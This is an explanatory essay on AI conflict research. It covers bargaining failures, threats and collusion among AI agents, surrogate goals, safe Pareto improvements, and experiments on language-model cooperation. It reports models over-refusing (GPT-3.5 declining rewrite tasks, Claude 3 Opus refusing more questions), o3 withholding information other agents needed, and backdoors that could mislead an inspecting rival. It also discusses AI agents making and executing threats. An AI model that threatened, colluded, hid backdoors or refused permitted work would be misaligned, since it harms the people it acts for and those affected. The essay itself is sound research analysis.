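# Which AI Conflict Research Is Worth Doing Without Suffering-Focused Ethics

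## What is AI conflict research, and why did people worried about suffering start much of it?

AI conflict research studies how to keep advanced AI systems, and people acting through them, from making damaging threats, fighting, or missing bargains that would leave all of them better off. It also covers collusion, where AI systems cooperate when people need them to compete or keep each other in check. The field draws on game theory and political science research on war. Three research agendas published in 2020 shaped much of the field, and the first came from a group whose stated purpose is to prevent suffering on a vast scale. Many people in AI safety have other priorities, such as human survival or harms already under way. Whether they also have reason to support this research depends on which part of it is in question.

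Suppose two water companies share a reservoir with 100 units of water, and each lets an AI agent negotiate its share for the coming year. If talks fail, the companies go to court, where each has an even chance of winning all the water and spends the equivalent of 20 units on the case. Court is therefore worth 50 − 20 = 30 units to each company on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than 30.

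The agents may settle on such a split, say 55 to 45. They may instead go to court and lose 40 units' worth of value to lawyers and delay, whoever wins. Or the first agent may threaten to disable the other company's pumps unless it receives 80 units. Suppose the second agent refuses, and the first disables the pumps anyway because it has bound itself to do so or wants others to believe its next threat. This is an executed threat: the target is harmed, the threatener loses something by inflicting the harm, and neither gets any water from the other.

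The same reasoning applies to disputes over things other than water. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni uses "bargaining" to mean any way of trying to settle who gets which resources. This includes lawsuits, automated trading, and talks between countries that are each building advanced AI.

### Why rational agents fight

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the researcher Jesse Clifton argues that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs with broad abilities at or above the human level, could end up in fights that leave both sides worse off than some available deal, even though one might expect very capable agents to avoid them. Building on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 explanations of war, Clifton lists the conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility can end up in costly conflict, and holds that the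 list is complete apart from a few implausible edge cases.

One condition is private information that its owner cannot or will not reveal. For example, the second water company's files might determine how good its legal case is, and only its own agent has read them. With a weak case it would win 30% of the time, so going to court is worth 10 units to it and 50 to its rival. With a strong case it would win 60% of the time, so court is worth 40 to it and 20 to its rival. If the first agent offers 40 units, the second accepts either way, and the first keeps 60. If the first agent offers barely more than 10, it keeps almost 90 when the case is weak, but goes to court with an expected 20 when the case is strong. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that the case is weak, the low offer is worth about 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76. So it makes the low offer, knowing there is a 20% chance of a fight.

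The agent with the strong case would sometimes just show its files. Once those with good cases disclose, silence looks like weakness, so nearly everyone ends up disclosing. But the files might also expose a vulnerability that the rival could exploit. Clifton suggests that AI systems could avoid this risk by making copies of themselves and letting the copies inspect one another and pass back only what the bargain requires.

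Even agents that know everything relevant about each other may be unable to commit to peace. If one country expects a neighbour to become much stronger, it may attack now, because the neighbour cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Clifton's other example is a holy site that two countries cannot divide. Both might prefer a lottery to a war, but the loser has no reason to honour the result unless something binds it to.

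The agents can also miscoordinate, because the reservoir has many possible peaceful splits and they may fail to settle on the same one. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, with a delay before either can verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand during that delay, so that the demands total 120%. Making the AIs better at committing doesn't solve this, since commitment causes the problem. Clifton thinks conditional commitments could help somewhat, such as a promise to bargain again if the first demands are incompatible.

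Finally, an agent's preferences can favour conflict. A purely spiteful agent wants to minimise what its rival gets, and an unforgiving one would rather punish forever than accept a settlement it dislikes. Clifton thinks such extreme preferences are unlikely, but milder versions make the other three problems worse by shrinking the range of acceptable deals. In the original reservoir dispute, each agent would accept anything above 30 units, so the range is 40 units wide. If each agent subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, neither will take less than about 43, and the range narrows to about 13 units. If each subtracts all of its rival's payoff, the only deal left is an even split, and both agents are indifferent between that and going to court.

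More capable AI might be much better than people at disclosing information and making credible commitments, which would remove some of these causes. Clifton gives three reasons for doubting that this will be enough. Early systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can design trustworthy successors. An agent that stops to build such a successor may fall dangerously behind its rivals. And some facts, such as how hard a very complex civilisation would fight, may take too many resources for anyone to compute or verify. Partial improvements could also backfire, because an agent whose commitments have become more credible may be bolder in making threats.

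It also isn't enough for AI systems to try to do what their overseers want, a property called intent alignment. Both water companies' agents could be perfectly obedient and still end up in court. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that aligning AI agents with different people does not prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. The paper uses "conflict" broadly, for any outcome among agents with partly differing goals where some alternative would make at least one of them better off and none worse off. This includes exhausting a shared natural resource as well as war.

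### Three agendas and their motives

Clifton wrote the first of the three agendas, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published in January 2020. In a preface published the month before, CLR said the purpose of the work was to reduce s-risks, which it defines as risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts. "Significant" means significant relative to the expected future suffering that present actions could affect.

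That wording replaced an earlier definition, which compared s-risks with all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. One reader of the preface pointed out that the old definition seemed to cover a fairly ordinary science-fiction future in which humanity settles a great many planets like present-day Earth. Another noted that an intergalactic civilisation would meet it if it used 0.01% of its resources on simulations containing suffering. Under the current definition, a future can still count as an s-risk without being bad on the whole, for example if 99% of a vast population flourish and 1% suffer greatly.

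In a comment on the preface, a reviewer for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, supplied much of the reasoning for why someone worried about suffering should work on conflict. An AI that is indifferent to people might kill them, but it would gain nothing by tormenting them. An agent making a threat does have a use for suffering, because threats work by endangering what the target cares about. If the target cares about the welfare of others, the most effective threat may be to make many others suffer. CLR therefore suggested that threats against altruistic values, by powerful AI systems or people assisted by them, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

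The preface supports this with a parallel to the Cold War and gives no probability. The claim is a judgement about where to look, and people with the same values can dispute it. The reader with the 0.01% example thought suffering might arise on a huge scale as a by-product, with no threat involved. CLR itself also names malevolence and accident as routes to s-risks.

Under the preface, a reader asked whether a focus on s-risks leads to different technical goals. Clifton replied that it certainly changes priorities within AI safety, but that the agenda favoured directions that people without this focus would also find valuable. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk still aims to reduce s-risks, and its recent projects include testing whether training a model on games of pure rivalry makes it spiteful.

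The second agenda came from people asking how AI could help everyone get along. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines its subject as AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Most of its authors worked at the AI company DeepMind. One of its examples is a driver who would let another car cross the lane if that car could commit to not staying there. Another is pandemic preparedness, where countries would gain from agreeing to pool medical supplies but would face strong pressure to break the agreement in a crisis. The paper counts disarmament and avoiding nuclear war among the cooperation problems with stakes in the trillions of dollars or millions of lives. None of this requires a view about the far future. The paper appeared in December 2020, but its first draft dates from August 2019, some months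 before CLR's preface, so it did not simply follow CLR's lead.

The third, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), is about human extinction. It examines 29 directions of technical research for their potential to help humanity survive. Critch and Krueger sort these by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems involved, because methods for one person instructing one machine may not work when there are many of both. The last four directions deal with many people and many AI systems. Critch and Krueger focus on extinction rather than global catastrophe in general because of its "relative concreteness, and agreeability", meaning that it is a fairly definite outcome and almost everyone wants to avoid it. They say explicitly that they are not arguing for survival as an overriding ethical priority.

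So people with three different motives arrived at overlapping topics within about a year. This is some evidence that the topics do not belong to one moral outlook, but weaker evidence about any single proposal, since two agendas can list quite different work under the same heading. The field has since broadened. More than forty people contributed to the report by Hammond and colleagues, including staff of Google DeepMind and many universities, and its case for studying conflict and collusion has no suffering-focused premise. Clifton co-wrote it, however, so the strands of the field have not stayed separate.

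### Values and grounds

A suffering-focused view gives primary or special weight to preventing suffering. Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* draws a further distinction that matters more for choosing research. A view is downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. It is upside-focused if it instead mainly recommends making very good futures more likely, typically ones with vast numbers of flourishing individuals.

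The words "in practice" matter in those definitions because whether someone is upside-focused or downside-focused depends partly on the evidence. Someone who thinks happiness and suffering matter equally is upside-focused if good futures look easier to bring about than bad ones are to prevent, and new evidence could make the same person downside-focused without any change in values. A downside-focused view might also give most weight to preventing something other than suffering, such as inequality or violations of people's preferences.

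Gloor uses an imaginary case to show how this affects priorities. Suppose that in 10% of futures life continues on Earth much as it is now, and in another 10% a civilisation spreads through space and creates suffering on an astronomical scale. Lowering the chance of the astronomical disaster by one percentage point would prevent far more suffering than turning every Earth-bound future into a paradise without suffering. On an upside-focused view, however, the largest difference in value is between an astronomically large paradise and everything short of it.

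Someone who rejects the suffering-focused view could still support conflict research on any of three grounds. On near-term grounds, only harms and benefits to people alive now or in the coming decades matter. On extinction-focused grounds, only humanity's survival matters. On upside-focused grounds, what matters is how much the research raises the chance of a very good long-run future. Few people reason from just one of these, but separating them shows which one a conclusion depends on. For example, a war between AI-run armies that killed ten million people but left civilisation intact would matter a great deal on near-term grounds and not at all on extinction-focused ones.

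Extinction would end all hope of a great future, but the extinction-focused and upside-focused grounds still differ, because humanity can survive and lose most of what the future could hold. Gloor notes that on many upside-focused views, even a perfect paradise is not all that good if it is confined to Earth, compared with one that spans galaxies. The best outcome may also remain unlikely even if humanity survives. Gloor personally estimates that a near-ideal future in space is about 40 times less likely than the wide range of futures in which humanity or its successors settle space with much less happiness. Suppose rival AI systems spend half of all reachable resources on a permanent armed standoff while humanity lives on safely. Someone concerned only with extinction would see no loss, while someone with an upside-focused view would see a loss on the scale of half the future.

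How much each ground supports may differ across six directions of conflict research:

- Work on surrogate goals would give an AI an added goal, so that threats fall on something harmless and not on what its owner cares about.
- Work on commitment races aims to stop AI systems from hurrying to bind themselves to demands that may turn out to be incompatible.
- Research on threat-resistant bargaining looks for ways to negotiate under which making threats does not pay.
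- Anti-collusion research tries to detect and prevent secret or harmful cooperation among AI systems, in markets for example.
- Work on crisis escalation aims to keep AI that advises or acts for governments and armed forces from turning a dispute into a war.
- Research on conflict-prone preferences asks how to make an AI less spiteful or reckless towards its rivals, even if it has already failed to adopt the goals its developers intended.

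## How can we tell whether a research direction depends on a view about suffering?

A research direction depends on a suffering-focused view if people who reject that view would have no good reason to support it. The work might achieve nothing they value, or so little that they should spend their time and money elsewhere. It might also address a problem they care about a great deal, but one that would have gone away without the work. Someone who says that surrogate goals are "only for people worried about suffering" could mean that the work is worthless to everyone else or just that it ranks low for them. Different evidence would count against each claim.

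Almost any conflict research has some value on almost any view. In the reservoir dispute, going to court wasted 40 units, and people don't need a theory about the far future to want their water companies to avoid that. But a project can have value and still be a poor use of scarce researchers. To rank projects, we need to know how bad each outcome is on a given view and how much each project would change the probability of each outcome. Whether a project would change those probabilities at all is mostly a factual question, so people with different values can work on it together.

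### Two conditions for making a difference

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) look for conditions that must hold for this work to achieve anything that ordinary work on AI capabilities and alignment would not. They consider only technical work, such as tools that let AIs inspect each other or training that avoids rewarding spite, not laws or treaties. Their introduction, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published, gives two conditions.

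One is that capable AIs would not avoid costly conflict on their own. This could be true because some AIs, such as a purely spiteful one, don't find conflict costly, or because AIs become able to start costly conflicts without becoming able to avoid them.

The other is that intent alignment is either insufficient or unnecessary for reducing conflict. If aligning an AI with its overseers were enough to prevent conflict, and the only way to do so, anyone worried about conflict could just work on alignment. Alignment might be insufficient because an obedient AI locks in a design that can't make credible promises, or because AIs unintentionally corrupt the preferences of the people they serve. A catastrophe might also leave overseers unable to correct an AI that has misunderstood what they want. Alignment might be unnecessary if developers can make an AI less prone to conflict even when it fails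 to adopt their goals.

For the second condition, Clifton and colleagues count only "unendorsed" conflict, which results from decisions that none of the AIs' human principals would endorse after suitable reflection. If the directors of a water company order their agent to wreck the other company's pumps, and would stand by that order on reflection, the fault is theirs, and better technical work on the agent's bargaining skills wouldn't fix it.

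The work may not be worth doing even if both conditions hold. Clifton and colleagues expect most disagreement to be about how likely and how large different conflicts are, and how much a particular intervention would help. They also assume without argument that the expected losses from catastrophic conflict are large enough to be worth thinking about. That assumption depends on values, because a threat carried out against simulated minds centuries from now is an enormous loss on a suffering-focused view but no loss on near-term grounds.

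### Won't very capable AIs cooperate anyway?

Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that as AI systems approach AGI, they will become so good at cooperating with each other that they can solve global coordination problems. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that if the hypothesis is true, people can concentrate on safety and alignment and leave the rest to AGI. Research on preventing conflict is useful only if capable AIs would not avoid costly conflict anyway, so if the hypothesis is true, that research would be wasted whatever one's values.

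There are decent reasons to believe that AIs will be good at cooperating. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that an agent which can't cooperate is bad at its job, so developers have a commercial reason to build the skill. AIs can exchange far more words than human negotiators would tolerate. An owner can also run copies of a model through a situation to show a rival how the model will behave. Dafoe suggested that two parties might put their AI delegates in a sealed box and let nothing out except a proposed deal or the news that there isn't one. Neither side would then have to stall or bluff to protect its secrets.

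Dafoe also gave reasons for doubt. People share a biology and much of a culture, and rival democracies can read each other's newspapers, but AIs may find each other much harder to understand. Their goals could also be stranger. Most people would refuse an even chance of doubling their company or losing it, because each extra unit of wealth is worth less to them than the last. An AI that values each unit equally would not object to that bet, so it would have less reason to avoid a risky fight. A bargainer may also refuse to let a rival inspect its internal workings. Even if it agreed, it might contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that reverses its behaviour, and the rival could misread everything it saw.

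As the previous section explained, Clifton replies that AIs may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can avoid them, and that even very capable AIs may make incompatible commitments. So even if superintelligent AIs would eventually get along, the objection fails unless AIs would also get along throughout the period in which they can do lasting damage.

Experiments with language models partly support both sides. The best evidence for the objection comes from trade. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer who privately knew the level of demand and a seller who didn't. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time. Before accounting for losses from delay, the most capable models captured 98.9% of the available gains, against 91.0% for the weakest group. The weakest group also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases,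 while the most capable models never did. The main failure was delay, as the agents took about three rounds on average where the theoretical benchmark took 1.25. If waiting reduces the value of a deal, this delay used up between 21% and 34% of the possible gains. So private information, one of Clifton's causes of conflict, rarely stopped these agents from agreeing. But they were negotiating only a price and a quantity, and neither side could attack the other.

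Models behave quite differently when each side can gain by cheating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. The models defected throughout in this and three similar games when they played only once. Defecting is a sensible choice in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma because it gives a player more whatever the other does. The models cooperated much more when they could sign contracts that shifted payments between them, or hand their decisions to a mediator whose plan was known in advance. Simulated selection for higher individual payoffs then increased cooperation further. Skill at pursuing one's own interests therefore seems to help cooperation once the right institutions exist,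 which is a reason to build them.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) let models write the contracts themselves. Two agents crossed a small board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step, and often needed chips that the other held. Negotiating contracts before moving could produce better joint results than ordinary trading. Without contracts, the agents did poorly on boards where one could reach the goal alone and the other could not. Such unequal bargaining positions are common in real disputes.

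Greater capability doesn't reliably make models more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason cooperated less in public goods games, where everyone gains if all contribute but each player does better by holding back. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested models that had no such incentive to hold back. Ten copies of a model held information that the others needed, could share it without penalty, and were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. When software automatically answered every request for information, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the tasks, and its main failure was not sending the others what they asked for. General capability and performance were almost uncorrelated across eight models, though that is a small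 sample.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also finds that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. This suggests that cooperation depends heavily on how developers train their models, which they can change.

These games are small, and developers have since released much stronger models than the ones in several of these studies. None of the games let agents design a successor or threaten a war. The results are weak evidence about AGI, but they make it hard to assume that capable agents will automatically cooperate. Someone who still finds the hypothesis likely should discount the expected benefit of conflict research accordingly, though how much that discount matters depends on their values.

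### A worked comparison

Every number in the following example is stipulated. None is an estimate. Suppose that a period of rivalry among powerful AIs can end in four ways. The parties may reach a deal. They may fight a costly war that humanity survives. Humanity may die out. Or one party may carry out a threat by making vast numbers of future minds suffer, while humanity survives. Three projects each make a deal more likely:

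- Project A moves 0.5 percentage points of probability from extinction to a deal.
- Project B moves 0.5 points from an executed threat to a deal.
- Project C moves 2 points from a costly war to a deal.

A project's gain is the amount of probability it shifts from one outcome to the other, multiplied by the difference in value between the two. On the upside-focused view below, a deal is worth 100 and a war 60, so Project C's gain is 0.02 × (100 − 60) = 0.8.

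| View | Deal | War | Extinction | Executed threat | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upside-focused | 100 | 60 | 0 | −100 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Suffering-focused | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1000 | 0 | 5 | 0.02 |
| Survival-only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-term | 0 | −10 | −100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |

Each view has its own scale, so gains are comparable along a row but not down a column. The suffering-focused row gives a deal and extinction the same value, which leaves out a separate dispute about whether humanity's survival would add to future suffering.

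On the suffering-focused view, Project C is worth 1/250 as much as Project B. Someone with that view can be glad that others work on preventing wars and still put no money into it. On the survival-only view, both conflict projects are worth nothing, because people are still alive after the war and the executed threat.

On the near-term view, Project B has no value because the threatened harm falls on future minds. If the harm fell on living people and counted as −50, Project B would gain 0.25 and overtake Project C. So near-term grounds can support work against threats, depending on who would be hurt and when.

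On the upside-focused view, Project B ranks above both alternatives. The conclusion one would draw from this row alone, that work against threats doesn't depend on a suffering-focused view at all, relies heavily on two of the stipulated numbers.

One is the value of −100 assigned to an executed threat. An upside-focused person who thinks that such a future has no value, but isn't worse than nothing, would change this to 0. Project B's gain would then fall to 0.5, below Project C's 0.8. The order switches at −60. According to Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, if nobody prevents threats, the future could lose much of its value or "even end up worse than nothing". People who agree that happiness and suffering both matter could easily disagree about which outcome is more likely, and they would rank these projects differently.

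The result also depends on how valuable a deal is. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) builds on an earlier argument that, without serious and coordinated efforts to promote the best outcomes, only a narrow range of likely futures would capture most of the achievable value. The essay rejects the inference that the future's expected value is therefore close to zero, since people may aim for that narrow range and reach it. But suppose that a typical deal leads to a mediocre future worth 20, and a war to one worth 12. With an executed threat still at −100, Project B gains 0.6, compared with 0.16 for Project C and 0.1 for Project A. An upside-focused person who becomes more pessimistic about ordinary good outcomes therefore has more reason to work against threats, even though their values haven't changed.

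The other number is the 0.5 points of probability that Project B moves. If researchers can't work out how to stop threats, or the developers who matter ignore their advice, the project might move only 0.05 points. On the upside-focused view, it would then gain 0.1 and come last. On the suffering-focused view, it would gain 0.5 and still come first by a wide margin. Its effect would have to fall to 0.002 points before it lost its lead over Project C on that view.

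The same arithmetic shows that an argument that conflict is unlikely can persuade an upside-focused person to work on something else without changing a suffering-focused person's priorities, even if both accept it completely. Suppose both give the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis a 90% chance of being true, and so cut the expected effects of Projects B and C to a tenth. Assume Project A keeps its full effect because it deals with causes of extinction other than conflict. On the upside-focused view, Project A now leads with 0.5, against 0.1 and 0.08 for the other two. On the suffering-focused view, Project B still leads because the alternatives are worth next to nothing.

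### Rarer conflict and less harmful conflict

Projects B and C both make conflict less frequent. Research can also make conflict less harmful when it happens. The label "conflict reduction" covers both approaches, but they appeal to different values.

Surrogate goals mainly make executed threats less severe. The threatener may still carry out the threat, and the failed bargain may still waste resources, but the harm falls on something that nobody minds losing. Suppose Project D leaves executed threats as common as before but makes 0.5 percentage points' worth of them no worse than a costly war. On the suffering-focused view, that gains 0.005 × 999, almost the same as the 5 that Project B gains by replacing those threats with deals, so making the threats rarer as well would add very little.

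On the upside-focused view, Project D gains 0.8 and Project B gains 1.0, because 40 units of a good future are still lost each time bargaining fails. If the upside-focused person values an executed threat at 0, the gains fall to 0.3 for Project D and 0.5 for Project B, and Project C beats both. Upside-focused people therefore have a lasting reason to care how often bargaining fails, while suffering-focused people care much more about what happens in the worst failures.

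The two aims can also conflict. As noted in the previous section, making AIs' commitments more credible could help them keep the peace but also embolden them to make threats. Suppose Project C makes commitments more credible and, besides preventing wars, moves 0.1 points of probability from a deal to an executed threat. On the upside-focused view, the project still has a net gain of 0.6, and on the near-term view its value doesn't change. On the suffering-focused view, it now does harm, with a net loss of 0.98. The project would stop being worthwhile above 0.4 points of extra executed threats for an upside-focused person, but above only 0.002 points for a suffering-focused person.

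## Who besides the suffering-focused has reason to want surrogate goals?

Surrogate goals came out of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to reduce s-risks. According to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work there in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post the next year. But the first example in Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* is about one person's money and life, not suffering on a vast scale. She wants to make money but cares even more about staying alive, and fears that an extortionist will threaten to kill her unless she pays. So she makes herself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, hoping that extortionists will threaten to make the sphere instead. She might still pay, but if she refuses and the extortionist follows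 through, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

People can't easily change what they care about. The developers of an AI agent might be able to give it an extra goal.

### Burning money instead of buying advertisements

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a commercial example. Alice tells Bob to leave the local market, or she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business. Bob has handed such decisions to an AI agent and instructed it to care exactly as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses the same $100 the advertisements would have cost her, and Bob loses nothing.

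To see who gains, suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $150 and bring Alice $150, and that the advertisements would do $400 of damage. Suppose also that Bob's agent takes some threats for bluffs and gives in to only 70% of them, and that Alice carries out the rest.

| Alice threatens to | Bob's expected loss | Alice's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| buy advertisements | 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 400 = $225 | 0.7 × 150 − 0.3 × 100 = $75 |
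| burn money | 0.7 × 150 = $105 | 0.7 × 150 − 0.3 × 100 = $75 |

Bob is $120 better off and Alice is no worse off, so she has no reason to resist the change. Bob still loses $105 on average, because a surrogate goal doesn't prevent the losses from threats that succeed.

The result depends on the two threats costing Alice the same. If burning money were much cheaper for her than advertising, she would make more threats, and if it were more expensive, she would go back to advertisements. Baumann calls a surrogate goal "threatener-neutral" if it leaves threats exactly as attractive as before, and he thinks this is hard to arrange because costs vary between threateners and change over time. For example, new mining technology might make platinum spheres cheap.

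Bob's agent must also be equally likely to give in to either threat. If it gave in to only 40% of threats to burn money, Alice would expect 0.4 × 150 − 0.6 × 100 = $0 from making one, and she would go back to threats involving advertisements. Alice has to believe all this about the agent, because she will threaten whatever she thinks it cares about.

If the two threats match perfectly, Alice is indifferent between them and might still choose the harmful one. DiGiovanni therefore suggests that the agent respond to $100 of burned money as it would to, say, $101 of advertisements, which makes threatening to burn money slightly better for Alice. A larger difference could compensate her for the risk that the agent doesn't really care about burned money.

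Some surrogate goals are poorly chosen. If someone afraid of being killed adopts "prevent murder" as a surrogate goal, a death threat targets both the surrogate and the original goal. A threatener might also combine two unrelated threats to raise the stakes. To discourage this, Baumann suggests a surrogate with no upper limit, such as preventing the creation of a sphere that is worse the bigger it is, so that a threatener who wants more pressure can threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a second threat. The agent should also ignore the surrogate when nobody is making a threat. For example, an agent whose surrogate goal is to prevent money from being burned shouldn't lobby against artists who burn banknotes.

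### The Demand Game

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines SPIs for players who let representatives act for them. Let Γ be the original game, Γ′ a version with fewer options and possibly different payoffs, and Π(Γ) the outcome when the representatives play Γ. Then Γ′ is an SPI on Γ if u(Π(Γ′)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every player with certainty, where u measures outcomes by that player's original preferences.

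The words "with certainty" distinguish an SPI from an ordinary good deal. The players can know that the change won't hurt them even if they can't assign probabilities to how their representatives will play.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, geologists find oil in a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each country can choose whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Each country's parliament appoints a commission to make these choices. Aliceland's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

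| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia: demand, army | Bobbesia: refrain, army | Bobbesia: demand, no army | Bobbesia: refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Either option with an army is better for a country than either option without one, whatever the other country does. So both commissions will raise armies, and only the four cells at the top left matter. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war worth −3 to each.

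The parliaments can improve on this without working out who should get the oil. Both order their commissions to raise no army and to treat a clash of demands without armies as if it were worth −3 to each side, though it is really worth 1. They can enforce this, for instance, by paying the commissioners accordingly. The commissions now face the same four pairs of payoffs as before. If they would have gone to war in the original game, they now make clashing demands without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. In the other three cases nothing changes.

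In the original game's only symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in sixteen and each country gets 0.75 on average. The SPI raises this average to 1. But Oesterheld and Conitzer don't rely on any such prediction of how the commissions will play. If the commissions were so stubborn that they would fight half the time, the same instructions would raise each country's average by 2.

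They do need two assumptions about the commissions. Removing an option that always gives a worse result than another must not change how the commissions play, and the commissions must play two games with the same structure in the same way, even if the options have different names. Each country's instruction must also depend on the other's, because a country without an army gets −5 if its neighbour has one.

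Some SPIs need only one side to act. In another of their examples, two people each deploy a robot, and the robots share a resource. The second robot guards the resource closely because the first would otherwise steal from it, and this guarding slows both robots down. The first robot's owner can commit it not to steal and adjust how it values the remaining outcomes, so that the second robot relaxes its guard and both owners gain. Bob's instruction to his agent is also one-sided, since Alice doesn't have to sign anything.

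### Can language models carry it out?

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat as they would an ordinary one. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write threat scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand, leaving 101. In one, a restaurant owner has refused to pay for a listing in a fraudulent business directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn its own money. Each scenario also has a pointless version, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

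In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would make a surrogate goal trivial to implement because these models already treated all threats alike. Others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore rewrote the instructions until the models' responses to ordinary threats varied and the models mostly saw through the pointless ones. They then sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often each model gave in.

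They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 on examples in which it responded to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure used separate prompts. The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing any mention of surrogate goals.
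- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The steps use separate prompts because a model may be less likely to give in to a threat if its prompt shows that the threat is harmless. If the first two steps work perfectly, the last step has to produce the usual response, because its prompt contains only an ordinary threat.

To measure accuracy, the researchers squared the difference between the probability that a model gave in to the ordinary threat before any change and the probability that it gave in to the surrogate threat afterwards, then averaged over scenarios. If a model gave in 60% of the time before and 50% afterwards, that scenario would contribute 0.1² = 0.01. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a shift of about 3 percentage points. Because 20 samples leave a lot of room for chance, they corrected for sampling noise, which can push the estimates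 slightly below zero.

Fine-tuning was the most accurate method, the three-step method was a close second, and prompting alone did much worse. But GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threat in the three-step method, which left valid responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. GPT-3.5 was also the only model fine-tuned, so the only comparison of the top two methods on the same model is shaky.

The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The researchers wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which an agent could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. In these, the three-step method changed the models' behaviour by at most 1 to 5%, depending on the model. A simple prompt that let the model reason first changed it by a little over 5%, fine-tuning by about 9%, and a simple prompt without reasoning by more than 10%. The simple prompt also made Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus much worse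 on some standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions, while GPT-4 was unaffected.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Newer models might well follow the instructions better, but understanding why one would want such instructions may be harder. DiGiovanni reported in 2026, based on informal experience rather than a test, that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs even with a lot of background material.

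The experiment covers only the target's half of the interaction. No threatener had to decide whether to believe the agent or which threat to make. The target could only give in or refuse. If Bob could run his own advertisements to counter Alice's, it isn't obvious what the matching response to burned money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest directly measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would be a much better test of whether the idea works.

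### How tempting should the surrogate be?

So far we have assumed that Bob knows what each threat costs Alice, but in practice she knows more about this than he does. Burning money might embarrass her in front of her investors, or she might own the local newspaper and advertise for free. If the advertisements are cheaper for her than Bob thinks, she will ignore his surrogate.

Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, first explains why anyone would carry out a threat. If everyone knows that carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off, the target can safely refuse. But a threatener may privately benefit from following through, for instance by gaining a reputation for toughness. Giving in then makes sense if the demand is less than the threatened harm multiplied by the probability that the threatener means it. With a $150 demand and $400 of harm, Bob should give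 in if he thinks that probability is above 37.5%. If he puts it at 30%, he refuses and sometimes suffers the harm.

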